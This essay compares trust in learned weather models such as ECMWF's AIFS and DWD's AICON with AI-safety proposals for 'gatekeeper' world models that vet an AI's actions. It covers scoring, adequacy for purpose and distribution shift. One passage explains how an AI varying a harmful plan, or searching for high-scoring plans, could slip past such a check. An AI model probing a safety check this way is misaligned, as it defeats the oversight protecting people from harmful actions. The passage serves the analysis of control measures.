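# Could learned world models of open environments be trusted as weather models are?

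## What makes a model of the world worth trusting

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Weather forecasting systems fit this description because they predict future states of the atmosphere from an estimate of its current state. On 25 February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began daily use of a new kind of forecasting system, which learns from past weather data and has no physics equations written into it. It runs alongside the older physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). Weather forecasters now act on the output of learned models like this one.

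Some proposals for AI safety would rely on a learned world model in a similar way, to check what AI systems do. A system called a gatekeeper would use the model to predict what an AI's proposed action would bring about, and allow the action only if the prediction meets a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The model might have to cover a company's computer network, a busy street or a hospital ward. Could a learned model of such a place ever deserve the trust that weather services place in theirs?

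Such places are open environments, meaning settings where things left out of the model, including people and other agents, can change the outcome. They also require more of a model than the weather does. A weather model estimates P(next state | present state), the probability of each possible next state given the present one. A gatekeeper's model has to estimate P(next state | present state, action). It must therefore be right about the effects of actions that nobody has taken yet, including some that nobody ever will take because the gatekeeper blocks them.

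### Written laws and fitted numbers

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and steps the equations for motion, heat and moisture forward in time. A learned model replaces the equations with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model, given a past state of the atmosphere, produces something close to the state that followed. ECMWF trained its first operational learned model on a record from 1979 to 2022, and the model forecasts in six-hour steps.

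The learned weather system still depends on physics-based modeling. Its training record is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. It also starts every forecast from the physical system's estimate of current conditions, according to ECMWF's documentation. Physics-based models are not fully transparent either. Climate models rest on written equations, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg as saying that the people who build and use them do not always understand which features account for their successes and failures.

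Learned models still differ from physics-based ones in that nothing in them makes their output obey physical laws. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF from the IT company Eviden, list this among the things that may weaken trust. They also list the decades of use in which physics-based models have been able to gain acceptance.

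### Adequate for a purpose

How far a model can be trusted may depend more on what it is used for than on how closely it resembles the world. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argued that when a climate model's output fits the observations, the fit can at most confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for some particular purpose. She was replying to another philosopher's claim that any such fit confirms the model itself.

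Parker later gave the idea exact definitions. A model is adequate for a purpose on one occasion if using it then achieves the purpose, which may be a matter of luck. It is adequate in a type of use if, whenever people use it in that way, they are very likely to achieve the purpose. The second definition is the one that matters for a gatekeeper. A type of use covers who uses the model, by what method, and in what circumstances. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours. The model is adequate if those forecasters, following their set procedure in the usual circumstances, are very likely to predict this correctly. The usual circumstances include computers that have power and a climate like today's.

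A precaution is generally worth taking when the probability of the bad outcome exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it averts. When heavy rain is forecast in a river valley, C/L might be a third for a family planning a picnic, so any forecast that separates likely rain from unlikely rain will do. An operator upstream has to decide whether to release water from a dam before the storm arrives. If the dam overflows, the loss could be a thousand times the value of the released water, which makes C/L one in a thousand. The operator needs a model that can distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, over the whole catchment and several days ahead. The learned system that ECMWF (2025) put into service on 1 July 2025 produces 51 forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather. One forecast out of 51 is already about 2%, so counting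 forecasts cannot identify a chance of one in a thousand.

The same forecast is adequate for the picnic but not for the dam, although it resembles the atmosphere equally well in both cases. The model might become adequate for the dam too, without any change to it, if there were a good statistical method for estimating rare extremes or a second reservoir to take the overflow.

How people use a model's forecasts matters as much as the methods behind them. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes describes the spring 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The National Weather Service had forecast that the Red River would reach 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if some did. Residents prepared for up to 51 feet, but the river crested at 54.11 feet and caused one to two billion dollars of property damage. The forecasters knew their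 figures were uncertain and had attached written disclaimers, but local officials treated the numbers as facts, and some took 49 feet as the maximum.

Judging a model's adequacy therefore differs from judging how accurately it represents its target. A highly faithful model can be inadequate because it runs too slowly for the decision at hand or because its users cannot understand the output. A model with large errors can be adequate if the errors reliably cancel. Parker grants that faithful models are often more useful, but argues that a model adequate for one type of use may not be adequate for another, so someone has to examine how the uses differ.

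The most direct way to find out whether a model can be trusted is to test it on a sample of its intended uses. That is often undesirable or impossible. Testing a model of radioactive fallout this way, for example, would mean waiting for a reactor breach. Evaluators then rely on indirect tests, such as how well the model traces the spread of other materials in other places, and the evidence gets weaker the more the test differs from the real situation. A gatekeeper's predictions about the actions it blocks could only be tested indirectly, because those actions never happen and there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

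### The argument that no such model can be proved true

Before Parker's definitions, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) raised a more radical doubt in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, if verifying means showing that the model is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, where the statement being tested already includes everything that could bear on it. Mathematics is closed in this sense, as are the purely mathematical parts of a model, but natural systems are not. They give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but left out a circumstance that turned out to matter.

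Models of natural systems are open in the same way. Their inputs are never completely known, and they average over grid cells, which loses finer detail. Even the observations used to test them rest on inference, because interpreting instrument readings and samples requires assumptions. When a prediction fails, the fault may therefore lie in the model itself, its inputs, the averaging or the observations.

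Successful predictions don't prove a model true either. Inferring that they do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since different models can give the same output and two mistakes can cancel out. In audits of groundwater models, researchers went back years later to compare forecasts with events. One review covered five such audits and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately, although many models of this type had matched past data well. Oreskes later reported that such models typically failed because an outside influence on the system had changed, commonly through something people did, such as pumping water, irrigating fields or building towns.

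Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model, but only partially and by degrees. They apply the argument to meteorology, among other sciences, and mention in passing that it probably holds for models in artificial intelligence too.

Parker accepts the warning that past performance guarantees nothing, but she objects to calling a model confirmed. Most scientific models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so it makes little sense to confirm a model as a whole. People who think they have done so tend to trust the model even for results on which nobody has tested it. A claim that the model is adequate for a particular purpose does not require the model to be true, and it is narrow enough for evidence to count for or against it.

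Openness remains a problem under this answer because Parker's definition includes the circumstances of use. When an outside influence changes, the model is no longer in the circumstances in which it passed its tests. How much that matters depends on how often it happens. Oreskes and colleagues raised a second difficulty in discussing nuclear waste. Modellers had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in that case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate. In a gatekeeper, a safety specification would play the role of those regulations. If whoever wrote the specification had left out some harm, a world model could serve its purpose perfectly and still let that harm through.

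### A good record without an explanation

A learned model's track record is often nearly all we have to judge it by. Some philosophers hold that a process that reliably produces true beliefs can justify them, even if nobody understands the process. In its crude form, this means counting past successes and expecting more, which the philosopher Eamon Duede calls brute inductivism.

A model can predict well without representing the world correctly. Ptolemy's system, with the planets circling the earth, predicted their positions better than Copernicus's did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits many decades later. But it would have been useless for any purpose that depended on the planets' true distances. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two imaginary models that both match a phenomenon's outputs perfectly, though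 only one shares its internal structure. Testing their outputs can't distinguish them. Neither can testing whether an explanation describes its model correctly, because such an explanation is based on the model and on records of inputs and outputs, not on the phenomenon's internal workings. The models' predictions might differ only when conditions change, which is when a user would most want to know which model is right.

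In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) holds that a track record can justify trust in a model nobody can explain, if there is good reason to think future conditions will resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter. Knowing which respects matter takes knowledge of the system itself, so a track record alone is never enough to justify trust.

Rathkopf's weather example is SEEDS, a learned model that starts from a few physics-based forecasts and generates hundreds more. Any of these may be physically incoherent. In the real atmosphere, the temperature of a layer of air determines its thickness for a given drop in pressure, but a generated forecast can combine an individually plausible temperature and thickness that don't match. The developers could not rule out such cases. A typical set has 512 forecasts, however, so a faulty one has little influence on the whole as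 long as the faults are neither too common nor too similar. The developers also corrected the resulting probabilities for bias and checked them against data held back from training. Rathkopf concludes that we should judge the whole workflow, including its checks and corrections, rather than the learned model alone.

The philosopher Ramón Alvarado has objected to this family of views that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which deep neural networks generally do not allow. Rathkopf answers that it is enough to know under what conditions errors arise and to have independent knowledge for catching them. This is a fair answer for weather, but Rathkopf himself acknowledges that where mature knowledge of the system is lacking, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around the model. No science of office networks or city streets is as mature as meteorology.

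The stakes also matter, so a dam operator has more reason than a picnicker to ask why a model forecasts rain. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the worse the consequences of error, the higher the standards should be for testing a model against the world, and the more transparency its users should demand.

### Four conditions

A model deserves the kind of trust given to weather models when its users know how often and how badly it errs, notice its failures within days, and use it alongside other evidence. Its probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast chance of 30% happen about 30% of the time. By this standard, the five-foot miss at Grand Forks was less of a problem than the town's having no figure for how large a miss to expect. As Rathkopf notes, following Parker, if 30 forecasts in a set of 100 show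 rain, that alone does not make the chance of rain 30%; someone has to check such figures against what happened.

Four conditions let weather models reach this standing, and the same four serve as the yardstick for every case that follows.

The most important requirement is frequent scoring, because most of the others depend on it. Weather happens every day, so each forecast can soon be checked. Oreskes cites a figure of ten million forecasts a year from the US National Weather Service alone, and credits the accuracy of weather models largely to repeated adjustments after bad forecasts. She contrasts these with forecasts that nobody alive today can score, of radioactive leakage ten thousand years ahead at Yucca Mountain, the proposed American nuclear waste site.

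The second condition is a long and stable record. It has to be long because the harmful events are rare. Thirty years of daily forecasts would contain only about eleven events that have a one in a thousand chance of happening each day. It has to be stable because a model can learn from the past only if past statistical patterns continue to hold, a property called stationarity. Weather records in Europe and the United States go back more than a century, with at least four decades of high-quality standardised data. Climate science also studies the atmosphere, but stationarity weakens as the climate changes. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) reports that the relationships learned by substitutes for climate models may not stay fixed under that change, and that a lack of trust among climate scientists holds these substitutes back.

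The third is a closed system. Given the argument of Oreskes and colleagues, this can only mean a system closed enough that what the model leaves out seldom changes the answer over the period of the forecast. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output usually shift the weather little over a week or so, but they can shift it a good deal over a century, and Oreskes names them among the reasons long-range prediction is so hard.

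The fourth condition is easy to miss because weather meets it automatically. The atmosphere does not react to the forecast, whereas drivers who hear of a traffic jam take another road, and the jam may never form. And nobody picks tomorrow's weather to make the forecast fail. This second half of the condition matters most for a gatekeeper. Suppose a world model wrongly clears one in a hundred harmful actions drawn at random. If its errors are independent of one another, an AI that keeps varying a harmful plan until one version gets through will need about a hundred attempts on average, and the version that gets through will always be harmful. The measured error rate was correct, but it gave no protection against repeated attempts. This can happen even if the AI intends no harm, because a search for plans that score well will also find plans the model has misjudged.

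Weather forecasting comes closest to losing this advantage through its data. Mahendran and colleagues point out that forecasts affect commodity prices and climate predictions affect insurance costs, which gives some people a motive to tamper with the models or their input data. They found no such attack on an operational system, and judged that one would take considerable expertise and sustained effort.

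## ECMWF's learned forecast model: trust built by daily scoring

ECMWF put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into service in February 2025. It had been running the model four times a day and publishing the forecasts since October 2023, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025). Other learned models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, ran alongside it, as did ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), whose scores go back to 1981. In 2024, before AIFS had any official standing, ECMWF included AIFS scores in its annual forecast evaluation.

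Sixteen months at four forecasts a day comes to about 2,000 forecasts, but earlier versions made them, because ECMWF replaced the test model on the day AIFS entered service. To judge the revised model, the developers scored its forecasts for the whole of 2023, a year outside its training data. The version that went live still had a fault in its rain forecasts, and ECMWF issued a corrected one in August 2025, a month after the ensemble version entered service. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF moved both to version 2, which also forecasts waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). With a new version every year or so, no single model builds up a long record. Users can instead come to trust the routine that tests each version, which fits Rathkopf's view that we should judge the workflow and not the model alone.

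### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

AIFS describes the atmosphere on a grid of points about 31 km apart. At each point, the first operational version held the temperature, wind, humidity and geopotential (in effect, the height at which the air reaches a given pressure) for 13 levels of the atmosphere, along with surface values such as the temperature two metres above the ground.

Training starts with the reanalysis. The model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and six hours earlier, and estimates the state six hours after that moment. The training program compares this estimate with the reanalysis for that time and averages the squared differences, giving more weight to some variables than others. It then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the average. Moldovan and colleagues repeated this 260,000 times.

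A model trained this way forecasts six hours ahead. AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in 40 such steps, each starting from the output of the last, and small errors can grow along the way. To prepare it for this, the developers added a second stage of training in which the model continues from its own forecasts, first for one step and then for more, up to 12 steps or three days. This stage uses ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2022 instead of the reanalysis, because the model starts from such analyses in real use. An analysis is the best available estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time, and IFS produces it by correcting its own latest short forecast with new observations. The training takes about three days on a supercomputer, and AIFS can then produce a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

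The test version had no physical laws built in, so it often forecast negative rain and sometimes forecast more convective rain (from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain. The developers added a final layer that turns negative amounts into zero and computes convective rain as a fraction of the total. This also made the forecasts more accurate. When they retrained the model without the limit that keeps total rain from going negative, its rain scores fell back to about the level of the old version. The limits cover only a few relationships, and nothing in the model makes it conserve mass or energy.

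### Scoring one forecast

ECMWF scores a five-day forecast made on Monday by comparing it with Saturday's analysis. Meteorologists call this verification, in a weaker sense than that of Oreskes and colleagues. The analysis covers the whole globe, including places where nobody takes measurements. But it comes partly from the physical model, so a centre that scores its forecasts against its own analysis has some advantage. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, note that smoother forecasts and analyses can lower the measured error in the tropics. Smoothness lowers the error less when forecasts are compared with instrument measurements.

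ECMWF therefore uses instruments too. Weather stations report temperature, wind, cloud and rain near the ground, and balloons carry sensors up through the atmosphere. Buoys and satellites measure waves, and satellites also supply estimates of the sunlight reaching the surface. To compare a station's readings with a forecast, ECMWF takes the nearest grid point and corrects the temperature by 0.65 degrees for every 100 metres between the station's height and the model's ground height. A thermometer in a valley still does not represent a square 31 km wide, so part of the measured error comes from the comparison and not from the model.

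A forecast's score can depend on the data it is checked against. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, compares the learned ensemble with the physical one. Early in the forecast, the learned ensemble looked worse when checked against the physical system's analyses, but not when checked against station and balloon observations. Forecasting centres also exchange scores through the World Meteorological Organization, using agreed methods, so each can compare its scores with the others'.

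One of the most common scores is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees give √6, or about 2.4, compared with a plain average of 2, because large errors count for more. Squared error can also favour an unrealistic forecast. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 mm at both towns the other half, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a mean squared error of 100, even though it describes weather that cannot happen. A model trained to reduce squared error therefore tends to produce blurrier forecasts with weaker extremes the further ahead it predicts.

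### Scoring 51 forecasts

An ensemble can avoid the blur by issuing many sharp forecasts, some with rain on one town and some with rain on the other. The members of the AIFS ensemble start from slightly different states, and the model adds random noise as it runs. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the model learns in training to shape this noise to reflect the uncertainty in the coming weather.

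Squared error would be a poor guide for training such a model, because blurred members resemble one another and the ensemble would then show too little doubt. The developers trained it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two members drawn at random, and E is the average over all possible draws. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, so the score does not penalize an ensemble merely for being spread out.

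If three members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the observation is 21, they miss by 3, 1 and 1 degrees, an average of 1.67. The members form nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Three pairs differ by 0 degrees, four by 2 and two by 4, an average of 1.78. The score is the average miss minus half the average difference, 1.67 − 0.89, or about 0.78 degrees, and lower is better.

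A single forecast of 20 degrees, the mean of those three, would score 1, because the second term is zero and only the plain error remains. Members at 10, 20 and 30 degrees would score about 2.56, because their spread is far too wide for the size of the error. The ensemble whose probabilities match the true ones has the lowest expected score, so a forecaster cannot improve the score in the long run by expressing more or less certainty than the evidence supports.

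ECMWF also compares spread with error. In a well-tuned ensemble, the standard deviation of the members should on average equal the root mean square error of their mean. An ensemble could pass this test with the same spread on days that are easy to forecast as on hard ones, so Haiden and colleagues also sort forecasts by spread into groups of equal size and check whether the average error rises from group to group. According to ECMWF's public list of faults, *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, the AIFS ensemble has had too much spread for a range of variables, including the temperature about 1.5 km up between days 2 and 8. Users who relied on that spread would have been more doubtful of the forecasts than they needed to be.

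### How much evidence a year brings

According to ECMWF, the ensemble runs four times a day and forecasts 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. That makes 60 maps per run for each variable, or about 88,000 a year. Each map covers the globe with about 530,000 points spaced 31 km apart. A year of forecasts therefore gives about 46 billion comparisons with the analysis for each variable at each level, not counting the separate ensemble members.

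Most of these comparisons repeat one another. If the model misplaces a storm 1,000 km across, about a thousand neighbouring grid points are wrong together. The storm will still be there six hours later, so the next map will be wrong too. Sixty runs also forecast the same Thursday noon, so if the weather then is hard to predict, many of them will be wrong together.

The size of weather systems gives a crude estimate of the amount of independent evidence. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a learned model at the German weather service, puts the wavelengths of large weather patterns at 1,000 to 8,000 km. If one independent patch of weather is 2,000 km on a side and lasts five days, the globe holds about 130 patches and a year has 73 such periods, which gives roughly 9,000 independent cases a year. Patches half as wide would quadruple the number, but no plausible patch size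 or duration brings it near 46 billion.

Nine thousand cases are plenty for judging averages. The sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of cases, so here it is about 1% of the typical variation between cases, and a steady lead of 5% or more over another model is unlikely to be luck. But a one-in-a-thousand event would appear in only about nine of a year's cases, spread over the whole globe, and the dam operator needs to know about such events in a single river valley.

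### Where the learned model is ahead

Over the past thirty years, forecasts gained about one day of lead time per decade, according to Ben-Bouallègue (2026) in *What is a realistic forecast?*. A six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of IFS at the longer ranges in the northern hemisphere for 2023. Haiden and colleagues put the lead of learned models at about a third of a day, or about three years of progress at the earlier rate.

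The physical system also improved over this period, which may explain part of the difference. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved its upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. Haiden and colleagues also observed that the lead of learned models tends to shrink over time unless their developers retrain them on recent analyses. A learned model's past scores therefore become a less reliable guide to its performance over time, even in a system as steady as the weather.

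Version 2 added a lead in wave forecasts. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, measured it against wave heights from satellites. The main comparisons with the physical system are these:

| Quantity | Learned system compared with IFS | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most upper-air and surface variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% lower | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Rain and snow, several days ahead | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day | Haiden and Chevallier |
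| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially smaller errors | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Generally larger errors, storms too weak | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Upper-air variables, ensemble version 1 | Up to 25% better | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature about 16 km up, ensemble version 1 | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
| Wind near the ground, ensemble version 1, against stations | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
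| Wave height, version 2 | Errors about 10% lower | Clare and colleagues |

The cyclone rows matter most for trust, because they concern the same storms. A port has good reason to use AIFS to find out whether a cyclone is coming its way, but it should look at the physical system as well to judge whether its sea wall will hold. Part of AIFS's weakness probably comes from its coarser resolution, since IFS works with points about 9 km apart. When Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event but forecast too little rain, and AIFS fell further short.

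ECMWF has kept both systems for such reasons. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* says the physical system "remains indispensable" for fine detail and for the links between air, sea and land. Through their advisory committee, ECMWF's member states welcomed the information the centre had given them about the learned system's scores and characteristics to help users build trust in it.

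### Six months with the forecasters

Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), went further in involving the people who would use its model. DWD trained AICON on its own reanalysis, using a 13 km grid, finer than that of AIFS, and three-hour steps. It began running AICON around the clock on 2 September 2025 and officially adopted it on 2 March 2026. In the six months between, its forecasters assessed AICON almost daily against ICON, the service's physical model, and other systems. One aim was to give them time to learn how the new model behaved and build trust in it.

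The forecasters concentrated on rain, temperature, wind and pressure in Germany and Central Europe, up to three days ahead. They generally judged AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work, but noticed that it tended to underestimate strong winds and sometimes overestimated the effect of mountains on rain. DWD attached no numbers to these judgements, so we can't tell how often the forecasters were right about the model. AICON forecasts are now part of the basis for DWD's official weather warnings.

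Over a full year, AICON beat ICON for most surface variables in the first few days, but it was worse at surface pressure after about day two. Göcke and colleagues also found that, starting about three days into a forecast, implausibly heavy rain builds up at the same few grid points along coastlines. In April 2026, AICON forecast an even weaker Typhoon Sinlaku than ICON did, and ICON's forecast was already too weak.

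DWD tested the second stage of training, in which the model runs on from its own forecasts, on a coarser version of AICON. This version had a lower root mean square error than ICON for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it lost detail at scales below 1,000 km. The developers therefore left that stage out of the final model, even though it could have improved the headline scores. Moldovan and colleagues faced the same choice with AIFS and settled on what they call a subjective compromise between realism and error.

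Successive AICON forecasts for the same day change less erratically than ICON's, and Göcke and colleagues suggest that forecasters may find such consistency more trustworthy. Consistency alone is weak evidence, because a forecast that never changed would be perfectly consistent. AICON does not, however, guarantee bit-for-bit identical output when rerun on the same input, as physical models normally do. DWD judged that the benefit did not justify the extra computing.

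### Good scores with faulty air currents

In the Hadley circulation, warm air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at height and sinks in the subtropics. This drives the trade winds and helps keep the great deserts dry. In version 1 of AIFS, the circulation's cells of rising and sinking air did not form properly, and vertical motion was too strong near the top of the atmosphere. Clare and colleagues report that version 2 corrected both faults, but that this did not directly improve its scores.

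So the model had beaten the physical system on most measures while misrepresenting how air moves up and down. Moldovan and colleagues deliberately gave vertical air speed little weight in the error that training reduces, which may be one reason the model got it wrong. The good scores were accurate for what they measured, but someone who relied on them when using the model to forecast how high volcanic ash would rise would have had no warning of the fault.

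Clouds show a similar gap. Skies are most often either clear or fully overcast, but the single-forecast version of AIFS predicted too many half-covered skies and too few at either extreme, because a forecast of half cover limits the squared error when the outcome is uncertain.

Ben-Bouallègue, who works at ECMWF, argues that evaluators should test the realism of learned forecasts as well as their accuracy. He divides realism into three types, each with its own kind of test:

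- Functional realism is closeness to what happened on each occasion. Scoring measures it.
- Structural realism is agreement with the observed statistics, such as the right average and the right amount of variation. Diagnostics, like the chart of cloud amounts, measure it.
- Physical realism is compatibility with scientific knowledge. Ben-Bouallègue calls the test for it falsification, borrowing Karl Popper's term for refuting theories by observation. Here the roles are reversed, and established theory refutes a forecast.

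A perfect forecast would pass all three tests, but improving one type of realism in an imperfect forecast can harm another. For a single forecast scored by squared error, restoring the right amount of variation can make the score worse, as in the example of the two towns. With an ensemble and a score like the CRPS, better calibration improves the score, which is a strong argument for training and judging models on probabilities. Physical realism still needs its own test, because a model that generates plausible detail may produce a feature that looks statistically normal but that a meteorologist would recognise as a mistake. Scores do not usually reveal such features, so someone has to examine individual forecasts.

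Learned models forecast Storm Ciarán's track well, but they generally underestimated its strongest winds and sometimes poorly represented the processes that strengthened it.

Researchers have disturbed the atmosphere inside a learned model at one place and checked whether the flow responded as expected from theory. This kind of falsification test bears directly on gatekeepers because no observation exists to score the result, just as none exists for an action that a gatekeeper blocks. Moldovan and colleagues cite these experiments as a sign that models trained on squared error still behave in physically robust ways. But the test works only because meteorologists have an independent theory of how air responds to a disturbance.

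Ben-Bouallègue concedes that people may want physical realism more than they need it, and that physical models produce artefacts too. He holds that realism still matters for trust, because nobody can read the rules a learned model has extracted from its data. It is still disputed whether realism can be measured with a number, which would let evaluators compare models and set acceptable levels. Until someone finds such a measure, assessing realism depends on expert judgement, which can catch only the faults experts think to look for.

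### How much the learned model owes to physics

AIFS never works from raw measurements, because its training record and starting states both come from physical models. According to ECMWF's documentation for the current ensemble, "No observations are used to train AIFS ENS v2." The physical model fills gaps when it combines measurements into a complete map. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that this process also checks the quality of observations, corrects their biases, estimates uncertainty and produces a starting state that is in physical balance.

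AIFS is nevertheless more than a fast copy of IFS, since a copy would not be more accurate than the original when checked against thermometer and balloon measurements. AIFS is trained to match analyses, which observations have corrected, not IFS's longer forecasts, which drift away from the real weather. Its record of accuracy is therefore its own, but it depends on IFS for the quality of its inputs, and so for the assurance that each forecast starts from a sensible picture of the world. This dependence probably also explains the ensemble's excess spread, because the ensemble starts from variations that ECMWF sized for IFS, whose errors are larger. When ECMWF changed how IFS makes its analyses in 2026, it had to retrain AIFS to match.

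ECMWF also plans to keep its physical system, which provides a second forecast to compare with the learned one. Its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, wrote in ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that the aim was to combine the strengths of the two approaches, not to replace physical modelling. Dueben and colleagues see a drawback in learned models' dependence on physical ones, because it ties their progress to the slow improvement of physical models. They add that the rapid rise in the scores of global learned models is starting to slow.

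A model trained on observations and started from them, with no physical model in between, would show how much the success of current learned models depends on physical ones. ECMWF is developing such a system, called Direct Observation Prediction, which Pinnington (2026) introduced in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*. Dueben and colleagues report progress towards global short-range forecasts from raw satellite data, but they consider it an open question whether observations alone contain enough information for competitive forecasts.

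World models of open environments are in the same position as these experimental systems, not AIFS. Nobody has a physical model that could reconstruct forty years of a city's traffic, or of activity on a company's network, as a complete and consistent record. A world model of either would have to get both its training data and its starting state from the partial records that sensors and logs happened to capture.

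## Learned weather models in record heat and after a change of input data

A long record of past weather helps a learned model only if the atmosphere and the way people measure it stay much the same, and both have been changing. When current conditions differ from those in a model's training data, machine-learning researchers call it a distribution shift, and weather models face several at once.

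The climate is warming. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared land temperatures in 2020 with the highest and lowest values at each grid point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. It found 162,751 new heat records and 32,991 new cold records, counting every point and time separately. In a steady climate the two counts should be roughly equal. A single event can inflate one year's count, and 2020 included a heatwave in Siberia, but a ratio of about five to one is hard to explain without warming.

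Measurements have changed as well. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which uses the same physical model for the whole period but draws on more observations, and more kinds of them, in later years. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Extreme Weather Bench* that ERA5 has known biases and is not stationary. Weather stations are an imperfect reference too, because sensors fail or are badly placed, and station owners correct the readings in different ways.

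Two analysis systems can disagree about the same day's weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat over land and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Many of the others fell on similar days and at nearby points. Still, a model trained on one system's data and started from the other's receives inputs from a different distribution, even if the weather is the same.

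These changes have done little harm so far, mainly because most of them are slow. The globe warms by a few hundredths of a degree a year, whereas the best ensembles in the study by Wessel and colleagues typically missed record temperatures by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees. Each forecast also starts from current measurements, which already reflect the warming to date. Learned models become less accurate as their training data ages, as Zhang and colleagues also note, but yearly new versions of AIFS have been enough to keep up with gradual change. Yearly updates would not be enough in a field that a war or a new law can transform in a week.

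### A new analysis system in May 2026

AIFS starts from the IFS analysis, so a change to the physical system also changes the learned model's input. Cycle 50r1, a revision of IFS that went live in May 2026 together with AIFS version 2, changed the analysis substantially. Before the switch, ECMWF tested AIFS version 1 on analyses from the new cycle. Clare and colleagues report that its errors in 2-metre temperature rose by up to 20%. AIFS had typically been 5–15% more accurate than IFS, so the largest increase would have cancelled its whole lead.

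In these tests, ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere had changed, but the atmosphere itself behaved as before. Version 1 had been trained on the old analyses and had probably fitted their systematic errors too.

The developers repaired this by fine-tuning the model, or continuing its training on new data. They used current operational analyses along with trial analyses from the new cycle, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. These five and a half months of data removed the loss, except for a small one in Arctic temperatures. Clare and colleagues think the data contained too few examples of how winter sea ice and the air interact in the new cycle, and they expect the gap to shrink as more data arrive. A few months were probably enough because the model only had to adjust to a new description of familiar weather.

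ECMWF could catch the problem early because it controls both systems. It chose the date of the change and could run the new cycle on past weather whose outcome it already knew. Without that test, daily scoring would still have exposed the fault fairly soon. Assuming about 9,000 independent cases a year, or about 170 a week, a 20% rise in error worldwide would be distinguishable from chance after a week or so. The operator of a world model of a company's network would face a similar shift whenever a supplier updated its software, often without any trial data from the new version.

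### Record heat, cold and wind

Retraining cannot prepare a model for an event more extreme than anything in its record, because the new data arrive only after the event. Zhang and colleagues tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on such events from 2018 and 2020. They compared them with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run of its physical model. Over all days in 2020, the learned models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days of the forecast.

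The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models interpolating between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations continue to apply in conditions that have never occurred.

Results vary more for individual events. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which learned models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

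### What a single run gains on record days

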